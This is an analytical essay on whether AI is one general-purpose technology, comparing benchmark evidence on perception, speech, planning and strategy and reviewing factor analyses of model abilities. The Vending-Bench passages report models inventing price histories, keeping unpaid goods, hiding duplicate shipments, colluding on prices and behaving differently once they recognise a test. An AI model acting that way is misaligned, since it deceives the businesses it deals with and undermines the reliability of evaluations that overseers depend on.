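OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025) describes a single model that accepts speech and photographs, replies in speech, calls other programs and can connect to the public phone network. Suppose a site manager tells an assistant built on a model like this: "Look at this photo of a broken pump, phone the supplier and arrange a repair." It might go as follows:

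1. Software converts the photograph and the manager's speech into tokens and puts them in one sequence.
2. From that sequence, the model works out that the casing has cracked, and reads the pump's serial number from its plate.
3. The model writes a request to search the firm's purchase records. The search program returns the supplier's phone number and the date the warranty ends.
4. The model asks the phone software to place the call. The supplier's voice arrives as sound tokens, and the model produces sound tokens in reply.
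5. The supplier offers a free visit on Thursday or a paid one today. The model looks up when the site next needs the pump, and either picks a visit or asks the manager.
6. The model writes the booking into the calendar and tells the manager what it has arranged.

The purchase records, phone network and calendar are older technology. The model contributes the perception, the conversation and the choice between visits. It also keeps everything in one sequence, so it can still refer to the cracked casing when the supplier asks what went wrong.

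Any of these steps can fail. OpenAI's gpt-realtime, released in August 2025, scored 66.5% on a test of spoken requests that require calls to other programs, up from 49.7% for the previous model. Systems have improved a lot since then.

### Does training on one function improve another?

Researchers have found that learning one function can make a model better at another, which they call *positive transfer*, or worse at it, which they call *interference*. Positive transfer gives a combined model an advantage that no collection of separate programs could match. But if learning to see made a model worse at language, for example, a single network would be a compromise, and developers might do better with specialized models.

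Tong and colleagues trained models from scratch, so nothing they measured came from an existing language model. In one experiment, they trained each model on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of either plain text, video or captioned pictures. All of these models did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of image questions alone, even though that model had five times as much data for the task.

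They found something similar with navigation, the closest their study comes to planning. The model was given four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as text, and had to predict the next view. With total training fixed at 200 billion tokens, performance levelled off once navigation data made up about 1% of it. The rest of the ability came from general training. However, planning also required a separate search procedure, which proposed 120 sequences of movements at a time, used the model to predict where each would lead, and favoured those that ended closest to the goal.

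Khandelwal and colleagues reached a less cheerful result. They ran 268 experiments on models with between 457 million and 8.3 billion parameters (another name for weights), and measured how well each model predicted text, images and sound that it had not trained on. They then fitted an equation in which other material in the training mixture changes how much the relevant data is worth:

effective data = actual data × e^(*v* × *h*)

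Here *h* is the other material's share of the mixture, and *v* measures its influence. A positive *v* means that it helps and a negative *v* that it interferes. Putting their estimates into the equation for a mixture that is half one material and half the other gives these values:

| What the model is learning | Other half of the mixture | *v* | Value of each token, compared with no transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
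| Text | Images | −0.558 | 76% |
| Describing images | Text | +0.400 | 122% |
| Generating images | Text | −0.716 | 70% |
| Sound | Images | −0.795 | 67% |

Text thus helps a model describe pictures but hinders it in producing them. Sound had no reliable effect on text or images. Text, images and sound also compete for capacity in the network. When text makes up only a tenth of the training data, the model learns it as though it had 66% of its parameters. At the same share, the figure is 47% for images and 19% for sound. This competition matters less as models grow.

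The two studies reached different results on image generation, which Tong and colleagues found improved when they added text. Differences in design could explain this. Khandelwal and colleagues turned images into a fixed vocabulary of codes, whereas Tong and colleagues mostly used an image encoder that had already learned from captions, and gave text and images partly separate sets of weights. Khandelwal and colleagues warn that their numbers probably depend on how they made their tokens. Interference may therefore be partly a result of engineering choices, which developers can change, rather than a fixed consequence of combining functions.

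Results for sight and sound are more encouraging. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) reports that training on both together raised a sound-classification score from 30.9 to 39.4 and a video-classification score from 16.1 to 22.1, even when only one of the two was available in the test. In *WAVE* (2025), a model trained jointly on sound, video and text outperformed separately trained specialists on seven of eight tasks.

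These were fairly small research models. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar check on a multimodal model meant for general use. The developers trained it on the same text and images as two narrower models, then added sound, and reported no loss of language ability. The report also claims that the different kinds of data improved one another, but the score on one video test rose only from 69.22 to 69.25, which is better evidence that combining them did no harm than that it helped.

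Less evidence exists on whether perception, conversation, planning and strategy improve one another, since most of these experiments vary the kind of data rather than the kind of thinking. *Mage-VL* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Its developers replaced a stage of visual instruction with written exercises in mathematics and programming, then trained the model on images with rewards. The model's average score across 24 image tests rose, and the reward stage needed 2,175 steps instead of 4,415. Practice at reasoning in words seems to have made it easier for the model to learn to reason about pictures.

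### One network or several models?

Voice assistants used to rely on one model to turn speech into text, another to write a reply and a third to read it aloud. OpenAI replaced that chain with a single model in gpt-realtime, and said this cut delays and preserved nuance in the speaker's voice. The newer version described in *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* also accepts text, sound and images in one model.

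In July 2026 OpenAI partly reversed course. *Introducing GPT‑Live* describes a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time, but hands web searches and harder reasoning to a different model, at first GPT-5.5, and keeps talking while it waits. Uberti and Malkani, in *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live*, explain that the new design also removed a small model used only to predict when the user had finished speaking. OpenAI had therefore merged turn-taking with speech, but separated speech from harder reasoning, in the same product. By September, GPT-6 models were handling the delegated work, according to *刚刚，ChatGPT能“开口干活”了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Users could ask aloud for the product to check email, move a meeting or build a website, although they had to approve sensitive actions, such as sending an email, on the screen.

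Even a single network may have internal divisions. Many large models are *mixtures of experts*, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts. Tong and colleagues found that these parts developed their roles without being assigned them. Most specialised in text, but the later layers had more parts that handled images or both text and images. Khandelwal and colleagues found no such separation in their models.

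Whether it matters if AI is one technology or many depends on what "more general" means. If it means breadth of use, the distinction hardly matters. A business that wants its pump repaired has no reason to care how many models were involved, just as it doesn't ask how many power stations supply its electricity.

AI's breadth of function depends on whether one counts part of a product or all of it. GPT-Live performs fewer functions than ChatGPT's whole voice product. But if whole products count, so does a 2015 smartphone, which could recognise speech, plan a route and play chess. It couldn't combine these abilities to handle a request its makers had not foreseen. Current products can, whether they use one network or several.

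The difference matters most for how much work a new use takes. Joining four programs is laborious if each pair needs its own format for exchanging information. If all four can read and write ordinary language, one can pass messages between the other three, and nobody has to design a new format for each job. This is why a product made of several models can count as a system whose parts are easy to combine. However, some information is lost when the programs communicate in text. For example, a written summary of a phone call may leave out the hesitation in the supplier's voice when he promised to come on Thursday.

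Bender is therefore right that "AI" is a label for many technologies, but some systems under that label combine several of them. A protein-folding program and a shop's recommendation engine are still different systems, and a forecaster who adds their abilities to a chatbot's is making the mistake Bender describes. Bender's list of separate technologies also includes translation, transcription and text generation, though, and one model can now do all three.

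### An application, a general-purpose technology or a large system?

In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Vasant Dhar argues that pre-trained models are a general-purpose technology by contrasting them with older applications, such as a program that predicts pneumonia. Developers trained that program on one hospital's patients, and it might not work at another hospital. A pre-trained model applies knowledge of other diseases, places and circumstances to the same problem. Dhar also writes that knowledge now transfers "seamlessly" between applications. That is too strong, given the interference that Khandelwal and colleagues measured, but his main point still holds.

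In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes*, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) argue that "general-purpose technology" is the wrong category for AI because it suits an individual technology, whereas AI depends on algorithms, computing power and data that have to develop together. A carmaker developing self-driving cars needs both more accurate algorithms and chips that use less of the battery. A hospital needs algorithms whose results can be explained, and access to medical records, which privacy rules may restrict. Vannuccini and Prytkova prefer to call AI a *large technical system*, a term historians of technology use for networks of equipment and organisations such as railways and telecommunications.

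Part of Vannuccini and Prytkova's case has aged because they first made it before ChatGPT, when they could describe most neural networks as tied to a single task and say that AI had close substitutes in nearly all of its uses. Their account of AI's components has lasted better, and it remains in the journal version, *Artificial Intelligence's new clothes* (2024). But that account does not show that AI isn't a general-purpose technology. One of their own examples of a large technical system is electricity supply, a description that fits the grid, yet electricity is also the standard example of a general-purpose technology, as the electric motor illustrates.

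Their view also explains why AI's functions may not advance together. Historians call a component that has fallen behind the rest of a system a *reverse salient*, and the supply of pictures and recordings may be one. Developers have far more text than good images or sound, and training on the same data again soon stops helping. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a second pass through the same images is worth 63% as much as new ones, a third pass 23% and a fifth 3%. A model could therefore keep getting better at conversation while its perception stalls for lack of new data, even though the same network does both.

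## How well does AI perceive, speak, plan and strategise?

The forecasters' argument depends on AI being able to perform each of the main cognitive functions. The best results for each function support the argument directly if they come from general models, but results from specialised systems such as chess engines help only if somebody can connect those systems to the ones that perform the other functions.

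### Perception

Perceiving means getting usable information from raw sights and sounds. With images, this includes reading a label, counting chairs, following one cable through a tangle and telling which way a person is looking.

Many tests of perception partly measure something else. One example is MMMU, a widely used set of university-level questions about pictures and diagrams. *MMGist* (2026) reports that five models still scored 51.2% when given the questions without the pictures. Sometimes the wording gave the answer away, and sometimes the models already knew the fact. A high score on MMMU may therefore reflect knowledge as much as sight.

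Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, tried to reduce this problem. They assembled 2,876 questions with short answers, and kept a question only if it was clear, had one correct answer that the picture alone supported, and gave no clue to that answer in its wording. Three people also had to answer it independently, and all three had to be right. They then tested eight models. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 65.6% of the questions right in at least one of three tries. Its scores varied a great deal between abilities, as did those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

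| Ability | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising shapes | 61.9% | 89.9% |
| Tracing lines | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Telling mirror images apart | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Reading charts | 55.8% | 78.7% |
| Reading the content of text in pictures | 16.8% | 45.3% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |
| All questions | 37.2% | 65.6% |

Allowing three tries can raise a model's score. If a model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly on any one try, its chance of succeeding at least once in three independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. A score of about 66% could come from a model with a 30% chance of answering each question correctly on any one try, or from a model that always got the same 66% of the questions right and missed the rest. Astra's accuracy on a single try therefore lies between about 30% and 66%.

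The choice of questions, on the other hand, makes the models look worse. Su and colleagues dropped questions that people got wrong and questions that were too easy for models, which partly explains the gap between 100% for people and 65.6% for Astra. *WorldBench* (2026), a set of 2,000 questions about a wide range of images, is similarly skewed because its makers looked for questions that leading models answered incorrectly. Tests like these are good evidence that particular gaps exist, but not of how often a model will misread a picture in an ordinary office.

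Some of the mistakes would still be worrying in an office. One picture in Su and colleagues' test has a speech bubble containing the misspelt word "cirto". Four models, including Astra, read it as "grito", the Spanish for "shout", in all three tries. Substituting the expected word for the printed one could cause mistakes in proofreading or copying serial numbers. In another question, the task is to count the rings that are exactly the same colour as a marked one. The answer is 106, and Astra gave 56, 78 and 121. All four models also missed a panda hidden in a pattern of zigzag stripes, and most of their guesses were cats and tigers.

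Su and colleagues warn that a model may answer wrongly because it misunderstands the question or reasons badly about what it sees, not only because it sees poorly. Counting might be easier to fix than the score suggests, because an ordinary image-processing program that sorts pixels by colour could probably count the rings, and a general model could write that program. The weakness would then apply more to a model working alone than to one with tools.

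General models can see well enough to operate a computer from what is on the screen. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These tasks also require planning, so the score isn't a pure measure of perception, but a model couldn't complete them without finding the right buttons.

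All these results come from general multimodal models, so they bear directly on the forecasters' premise. AI's perception has improved quickly, but it still fails at some things any attentive adult can do.

### Speech

Conversing aloud involves recognising words, working out what the speaker means, and replying quickly enough to keep the conversation going. Researchers have measured word recognition for longest. Their usual score is the *word error rate*, which *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) describes as a measure of how many words differ between a system's transcript and a correct one. In full:

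word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

If someone says "send the plumber on Thursday" and a system transcribes it as "send a plumber Thursday", one of the five words is wrong and another is missing. That is an error rate of 40%, although the plumber will still come on the right day. Transcribing it as "send the plumber on Tuesday" gives an error rate of 20%, but the plumber will come on the wrong day.

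In *mu-bench*, Li and Ray (2026) designed a measure that avoids this problem. They collected 250 phone calls, containing 4,270 utterances, in which people spoke to a bank's AI agent in Mandarin, Vietnamese, Turkish, Spanish or English. Many of the utterances contained names, email addresses or confirmation codes. A language model judged whether each transcript preserved the caller's meaning, and its judgments matched human raters' considerably better than the word error rate did. The best of six commercial transcription services got 11.9% of utterances wrong, and all six did worst on Mandarin.

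An error rate of 11.9% is high for a bank. If a caller has to give five details and the agent gets each one right 88.1% of the time, it will get all five right in only about 53% of calls (0.881⁵), assuming errors are independent. Errors probably cluster, since a caller on a bad line will have trouble with every detail, and this would make error-free calls more common. The agent can also read each detail back for confirmation. But customers who have to correct it in about half of their calls will soon ask for a person.

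Perfect transcription is the wrong standard for AI, because people also make mistakes. In 2016 Microsoft researchers found that professional transcribers got about 6% of words wrong in one set of recorded phone conversations and about 11% in another. These figures are not directly comparable with Li and Ray's, which count utterances rather than words.

On clear recordings in a well-resourced language, today's models do about as well as those transcribers. *OmniTag-LLM* (2026) compares eleven models on speeches from the European Parliament. Their word error rates ranged from 6.3% to 11.7% in English and from 9.3% to 57.7% in German. The model with the lowest error rate in English had the highest in German.

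The differences are far greater when more languages are compared. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) tested Whisper large-v3, a widely used speech-recognition model from OpenAI, on 20 clips in each of 58 languages. It measured errors by character because some languages do not put spaces between words. Whisper got about 1% of characters wrong in Spanish, Italian and Dutch. The error rate was 144% in Somali, 158% in Khmer and 181% in Amharic. Rates can exceed 100%, the score for a blank transcript, because added text that nobody spoke also counts as errors.

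The same tests included a version of Whisper that developers had trained further on Malay. It transcribed English as well as before, with 3.5% of words wrong, but its character error rate in a typical language had risen to 105%. This is a severe case of the interference between kinds of training that Khandelwal and colleagues measured, and a test in English alone would not have shown it.

Speech-recognition systems have trouble with some accents even within one language. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) compares systems by release date and finds persistent gaps in error rates between minority varieties of English and mainstream American English. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) reports that earlier tests also found severe drops in accuracy for some English accents, and that average scores on everyday conversation hide how poorly systems handle specialist terms in fields such as medicine and law.

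Listening also involves recognising how a speaker feels. *OmniTag-LLM* also reports that none of the eleven models correctly identified the speaker's emotion more than 56.3% of the time in a standard set of acted conversations. Human listeners disagree about emotions too, so 100% would be an unreasonable target, but a model at this level would often miss a supplier's uncertainty about Thursday.

A person on the phone expects a reply within a second or so, but a reasoning model may work on a hard problem for minutes, so developers of live voice systems have to trade speed against depth of reasoning. OpenAI has GPT-Live pass harder reasoning to a different model. This is indirect evidence that models reason less well in speech than in text, since OpenAI would have had little reason to use a second model if the voice model could reason equally well by itself. The arrangement may still work well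 for the caller, much as a receptionist can say "let me check" and ask a colleague.

Specialised systems still have an edge in difficult conditions. *An Omnilingual-ASR-Based Speech-LLM System for the 2nd MLC-SLM Challenge* (2026) describes a system that works out who said what in recorded two-person conversations, across 21 languages and accents. One part splits the recording into stretches of speech, another sorts them by speaker, and a third transcribes them. The error rate was about 29%, compared with 79% for the organisers' baseline, a single fine-tuned speech model. The commercial services in Li and Ray's test are also specialised for transcription. So the best evidence on speech supports a weaker version of the premise, in which specialised systems transcribe speech and pass the text to a general model. That version may be enough for the argument, since text is easy to pass between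 systems.

### Planning

A planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of possible actions, each with rules about when it is allowed and what it changes. A plan is a sequence of allowed actions that leads from the start to the goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck in Paris and a package that has to reach London. The plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it.

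Researchers have long used Blocksworld, a puzzle with toy blocks, to study planning. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a hand that can pick up a block from the table, put it down there, stack it on another block, or unstack it from one. The hand can hold only one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.

Here is a small problem, based on one in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026). Block A is on B, B is on C, and C is on the table. Block D is on the table by itself. The goal is to have C on A and B on D.

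| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack A from B | The hand holds A |
| 2 | Put A down | A, C and D are on the table, with B still on C |
| 3 | Unstack B from C | The hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on D | B is on D, and C is clear |
| 5 | Pick up C | The hand holds C |
| 6 | Stack C on A | C is on A and B is on D, as required |

No shorter plan exists, because A, B and C all have to move and each move takes two actions. An easy mistake is to put A on D in step 2, which leaves B with nowhere to go. The hand then has to move A again, bringing the total to eight actions. To avoid this, a planner has to keep track of where every block is and consider which later moves each move would prevent.

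Early language models were very bad at Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. As *Search, Fail, Recover* explains, they lost track of the blocks over a long series of dependent steps and consistently failed on problems with more than a few blocks. The best-known test, PlanBench, dates from that period. Corrêa and colleagues note that its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, which is now too easy to separate the best models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench tasks without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse by itself, but with a method that uses agents and a formal planning language, it scored 100% on three of the tasks and over 90% on the fourth.

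Corrêa and colleagues made a much harder test of 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight kinds, modelled on an international competition for planning software. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some need over a thousand steps. A separate program checked every plan, and the models could not use tools. The comparison included Scorpion Maidu, a specialised planner that won one of the competition's tracks in 2023.

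The researchers also gave every model a disguised version of each problem, which kept the logic the same but replaced the names of all the objects, actions and relations with random strings. A specialised planner doesn't use the meanings of names, so the disguise makes no difference to it, but a language model can no longer use the usual meanings of words like "stack" or "truck".

| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with disguised names (of 360) |
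|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (specialised) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 seems to have depended entirely on familiar words. GPT-5 succeeded about a quarter less often when the words were disguised, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6% less often. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) found a larger effect on short Blocksworld problems. The language model it tested produced valid plans 67.5% of the time with ordinary names and 40.0% of the time with every term for the relations between blocks renamed. The model never declined to answer, but it made more and more moves that broke the rules or made no sense.

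Recognising old puzzles does not seem to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on the disguised problems. In its written reasoning, the model identified four of the eight kinds, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. But compared with the versions that used ordinary names, it solved seven fewer problems across those four kinds, and also seven fewer across the four it never identified.

Gemini's lead over the specialised planner Scorpion Maidu is uneven. On problems about making sandwiches for children, some of whom have allergies, Gemini solved 44 of 45 and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On problems about exploration vehicles, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The specialised planners ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds, while a language model needs a cluster of advanced chips and uses orders of magnitude more energy. The test also counted any valid plan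 as a success, however long. When the task is to find the shortest possible plan, as a delivery firm might want for its routes, Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage.

Corrêa and colleagues did not test people. Few people would have the patience to work through a 477-block problem mentally, so specialised planners are the more useful comparison for problems of this size.

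Of the four functions, planning provides the best evidence for the forecasters' argument, because a general model has matched and slightly outperformed software built only for planning. The comparison may even understate the general model's advantage. The specialised planner, Scorpion Maidu, needs a formal description of every object and rule in the problem, which a building manager with a burst pipe doesn't have. Corrêa and colleagues point out that language models can work from ordinary language and incomplete information, which makes them easier to apply to new tasks. It also makes their plans harder to check, because nobody can prove a plan valid when the rules are vague.

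### Strategy

Strategy means choosing well when the best choice depends on what other people or machines choose. An insurer who expects a claimant to give up will offer less, and a claimant who knows this may threaten to sue.

Specialised systems have been better than people at several strategic games for years. Deep Blue did this in chess and AlphaGo in Go, and Libratus and Pluribus later beat professional poker players. None of them had to talk. Meta then built Cicero to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances in private and then all move at once. One part of Cicero predicted what the other players would do and chose its moves, and a language model then wrote messages to fit the plan. In 2022 Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents over 40 online games. It was an early example of conversation and strategy in one system, but Meta had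 designed it around a single game.

General models now play many games, though not all equally well. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), general models from five companies played one another at chess, poker and Werewolf. The models received the state of each game as text and had no tools or special training for the contest. The line-up dates from February 2026, so newer models would probably do better.

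In chess, each pair of models played 40 games. Nobody told them which moves were legal, and a model that proposed four illegal moves in a row lost. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with a rating of 1325, and GPT-5.2 came fourth with 933. These ratings follow the Elo system, in which a player's expected share of the points depends on the difference between two ratings:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

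Gemini 3 Pro is rated 392 points above GPT-5.2, so it should score about 90% in games between them. The scale sets the weakest model in the contest at zero, so these ratings are not directly comparable with human players' ratings. Most models opened sensibly and then played badly. The weaker models' positions worsened steadily, and they proposed more illegal moves as the game went on, which suggests that they had lost track of the board.

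The order changed at poker, where GPT-5.2 came first, winning an average of 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and Gemini 3 Pro came eighth, losing 15.2. (A big blind is a compulsory bet, and each player started every hand with 100 of them.) When an opponent raised against its compulsory bet, Gemini folded 44% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 8%, so Gemini may have lost simply because it folded too often. The differences in results are unlikely to be luck, because each model played about 180,000 hands and the players repeated every series of hands with their cards swapped.

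Werewolf is a game of deception for eight players. Two are secretly werewolves and try to avoid suspicion while the others discuss whom to vote out. Gemini 3 Pro was again at the top, alongside the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. Some other models struggled as the Seer, who secretly learns about other players and has to share the information without attracting attention. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude from these results that strategic ability has several separate dimensions. The best AI system at chess is therefore not necessarily a safe choice for negotiating contracts.

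#### General players and chess engines

Chess shows most clearly how far general models still lag behind specialised ones. In October 2026 Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen of Princeton released Queen, which chooses a move and explains the choice in words. They describe it in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026). Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that Queen is rated 2697, which is grandmaster level. But Queen uses a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, to process the board position. That network alone is rated 2987, while the language model alone is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

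By the Elo formula, the engine's network should take about 84% of the points against Queen. Adding the language model therefore made the engine a weaker player, but it can now explain its play. The figure of 514 is not a fair measure of the best general models, because Queen's language model is small. Queen illustrates how a general model can use a specialist system's skill, though this requires some engineering for each game. Most negotiations have no equivalent of a chess engine for a general model to use.

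#### Running a business

Running a business is closer to the strategic work that employers pay for. *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs, gives a model $500, a simulated vending machine in San Francisco and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, set its own prices and keep the machine stocked. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

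*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) described the first version of this test, in which every model had runs that failed. Models forgot orders or misread delivery dates, and some had long "meltdowns" from which they seldom recovered. The newer models are much steadier. GPT-6 Astra finished the year with an average of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, averaged $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Both did better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at $11,182.

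*Vending-Bench 2*, a page by the AI research group Epoch AI, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. Astra made about a quarter of that. The human figure is a calculation, and no person has completed the simulated year, so a real shopkeeper might make much less. The trend line that Andon Labs fitted to the leading models rises by $822 a month. At that rate, they would take nearly five years to reach $63,000, although AI progress has rarely been linear for so long.

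The models that did well bargained better than the mediocre ones. Andon Labs found that the best models got good prices by negotiating persistently or looking for other suppliers. They were not always honest. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and xAI's Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Such tricks may raise a score in a one-year simulation, but a real business that used them would risk losing its suppliers and possibly being sued.

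In a competitive version of the test, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. This is recognisably strategic behaviour, because the proposal pays only if the rivals believe it.

A low score doesn't always mean poor strategy. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest general models of late 2026, came twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. Fable recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. A model may act differently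 when it believes the money isn't real, so any simulated business is an uncertain test of strategy.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 of real money for each one and no human help (Faisal, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, 2026). The models had bank accounts, card payments, web hosting and email, but could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, although its businesses made no sales. Fable's businesses made 11 sales in total and lost about $203 each, and Gemini's made one sale and lost about $256 each.

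Three days is a very short time to find customers, and many new businesses run by people would also have lost money by then. A high ranking mostly reflected low spending. Still, the results give no sign that skill in games and simulations already carries over to finding something strangers will pay for.

The evidence on strategy gives the premise mixed support. A single general model can bluff, bargain and set prices without being rebuilt for each task, which neither Libratus nor Cicero could do. But the superhuman results in chess and poker came from specialised systems, and in the simulated business general models do much worse than a skilled person is estimated to do.

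### The four functions compared

| Function | Best evidence | Human comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | A general model, GPT-6 Astra, got 65.6% of Su and colleagues' questions right within three tries | 100%, because the test kept only questions that all three annotators got right | Counting, at 27.5% |
| Speech | The best specialised transcription service got the meaning of 88.1% of utterances right in Li and Ray's phone calls | No score on the same calls; transcribers got about 6% to 11% of words wrong in Microsoft's 2016 tests | Minority accents and languages with few recordings |
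| Planning | A general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 245 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 problems, against 234 for the best specialised planner | None; planning software is the yardstick | High cost, and no guarantee of the shortest plan |
| Strategy | A general model, GPT-6 Astra, made $15,515 in Andon Labs' simulated year; specialised systems are superhuman at chess and poker | An estimated $63,000 for a strong human strategy in the simulated year | Skill at one game often fails to carry over to another |

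## Do AI models have one general ability or many separate skills?

In the games contest that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran, the best model at chess came eighth at poker. If that is typical, developers have to build each ability separately, and nobody can infer how well a model will plan from how well it converses. But if abilities usually rise together, success at some functions is evidence of success at others, including untested ones. That would make the forecasters' argument much stronger, because AI could enter new kinds of work without anyone having to build each ability first.

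Psychologists have argued about the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The tendency is moderate. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between two such tests at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. They and others have applied the same statistics to AI, treating each model as if it were a person taking a set of exams.

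### How factor analysis works

Suppose five models take four tests, with these invented scores:

| Model | Perception | Conversation | Planning | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 25 | 5 |
| B | 35 | 60 | 10 | 15 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| D | 65 | 70 | 55 | 45 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 70 | 35 |

A model that does well on one test generally does well on the others, and scores on the six pairs of tests have correlations between 0.7 and 0.9. The ranking changes a little from test to test. For example, B converses better than C, and D beats E at strategy.

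*Principal component analysis* condenses these correlations. The analyst rescales every test so that its scores have a variance of 1 (variance measures how spread out they are), which makes a total of 4 for the four tests. The next step is to find the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of that total as possible. Here the best weights are almost equal, and the sum captures 3.5 of the 4 units, or 88%. One number per model therefore preserves most of the information about which models are better. If every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, the share for *k* tests is:

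share = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*

Four unrelated tests would give 25%, and four tests with a correlation of 0.5 would give about 63%.

*Factor analysis* resembles component analysis, but it tries to separate what the tests have in common from each test's quirks and random error. The percentages from the two methods are not strictly comparable. With only a few models, either method can find a pattern in noise, so researchers often compare their results with those from random tables of the same size.

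The analysis measures only differences between models, so a dominant common factor doesn't show that models are good at every skill. If you halve every strategy score in the table, the result is still 88%. Every model could be very bad at a task, such as counting rings in a picture, and the factor would be just as strong.

### One factor or three?

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors fitted the results best. The paper interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and next-word prediction. The factors overlap, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.51. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict words worse, so improving one ability may sometimes weaken another. However, 29 models is a small sample for this method, and even these three factors fitted the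 data rather poorly.

Ilić and Gignac tested far more models, 591 in all, and found one strong general factor. The average correlation between their 12 tests was 0.73, well above the usual figure for people. They expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one, as in human intelligence, but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading. They also warn that their tests were rather similar, which may have inflated the general factor. None involved spatial ability, for example.

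Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found a similar pattern in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They used scores from simple tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. Their predictions were accurate even though they fitted their equations only to models weaker than GPT-3.5. This is good evidence that success on some tasks predicts success on quite different ones. But programming skill drove much of the agents' performance, and programming was one of the simple tests.

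Two more studies found a dominant factor but interpreted it differently. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes it partly to the tests, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, thinks the factor is real but weakening. On a set of four tests, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length. Krakauer sees this as a sign of specialisation, but the later group contains only four models, so I would put little weight on the drop.

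Epoch AI has the most varied tests, including video, computer use and a factory-building game. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains only about half the variation in scores.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
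| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% by the first component, about 97% by the first three |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
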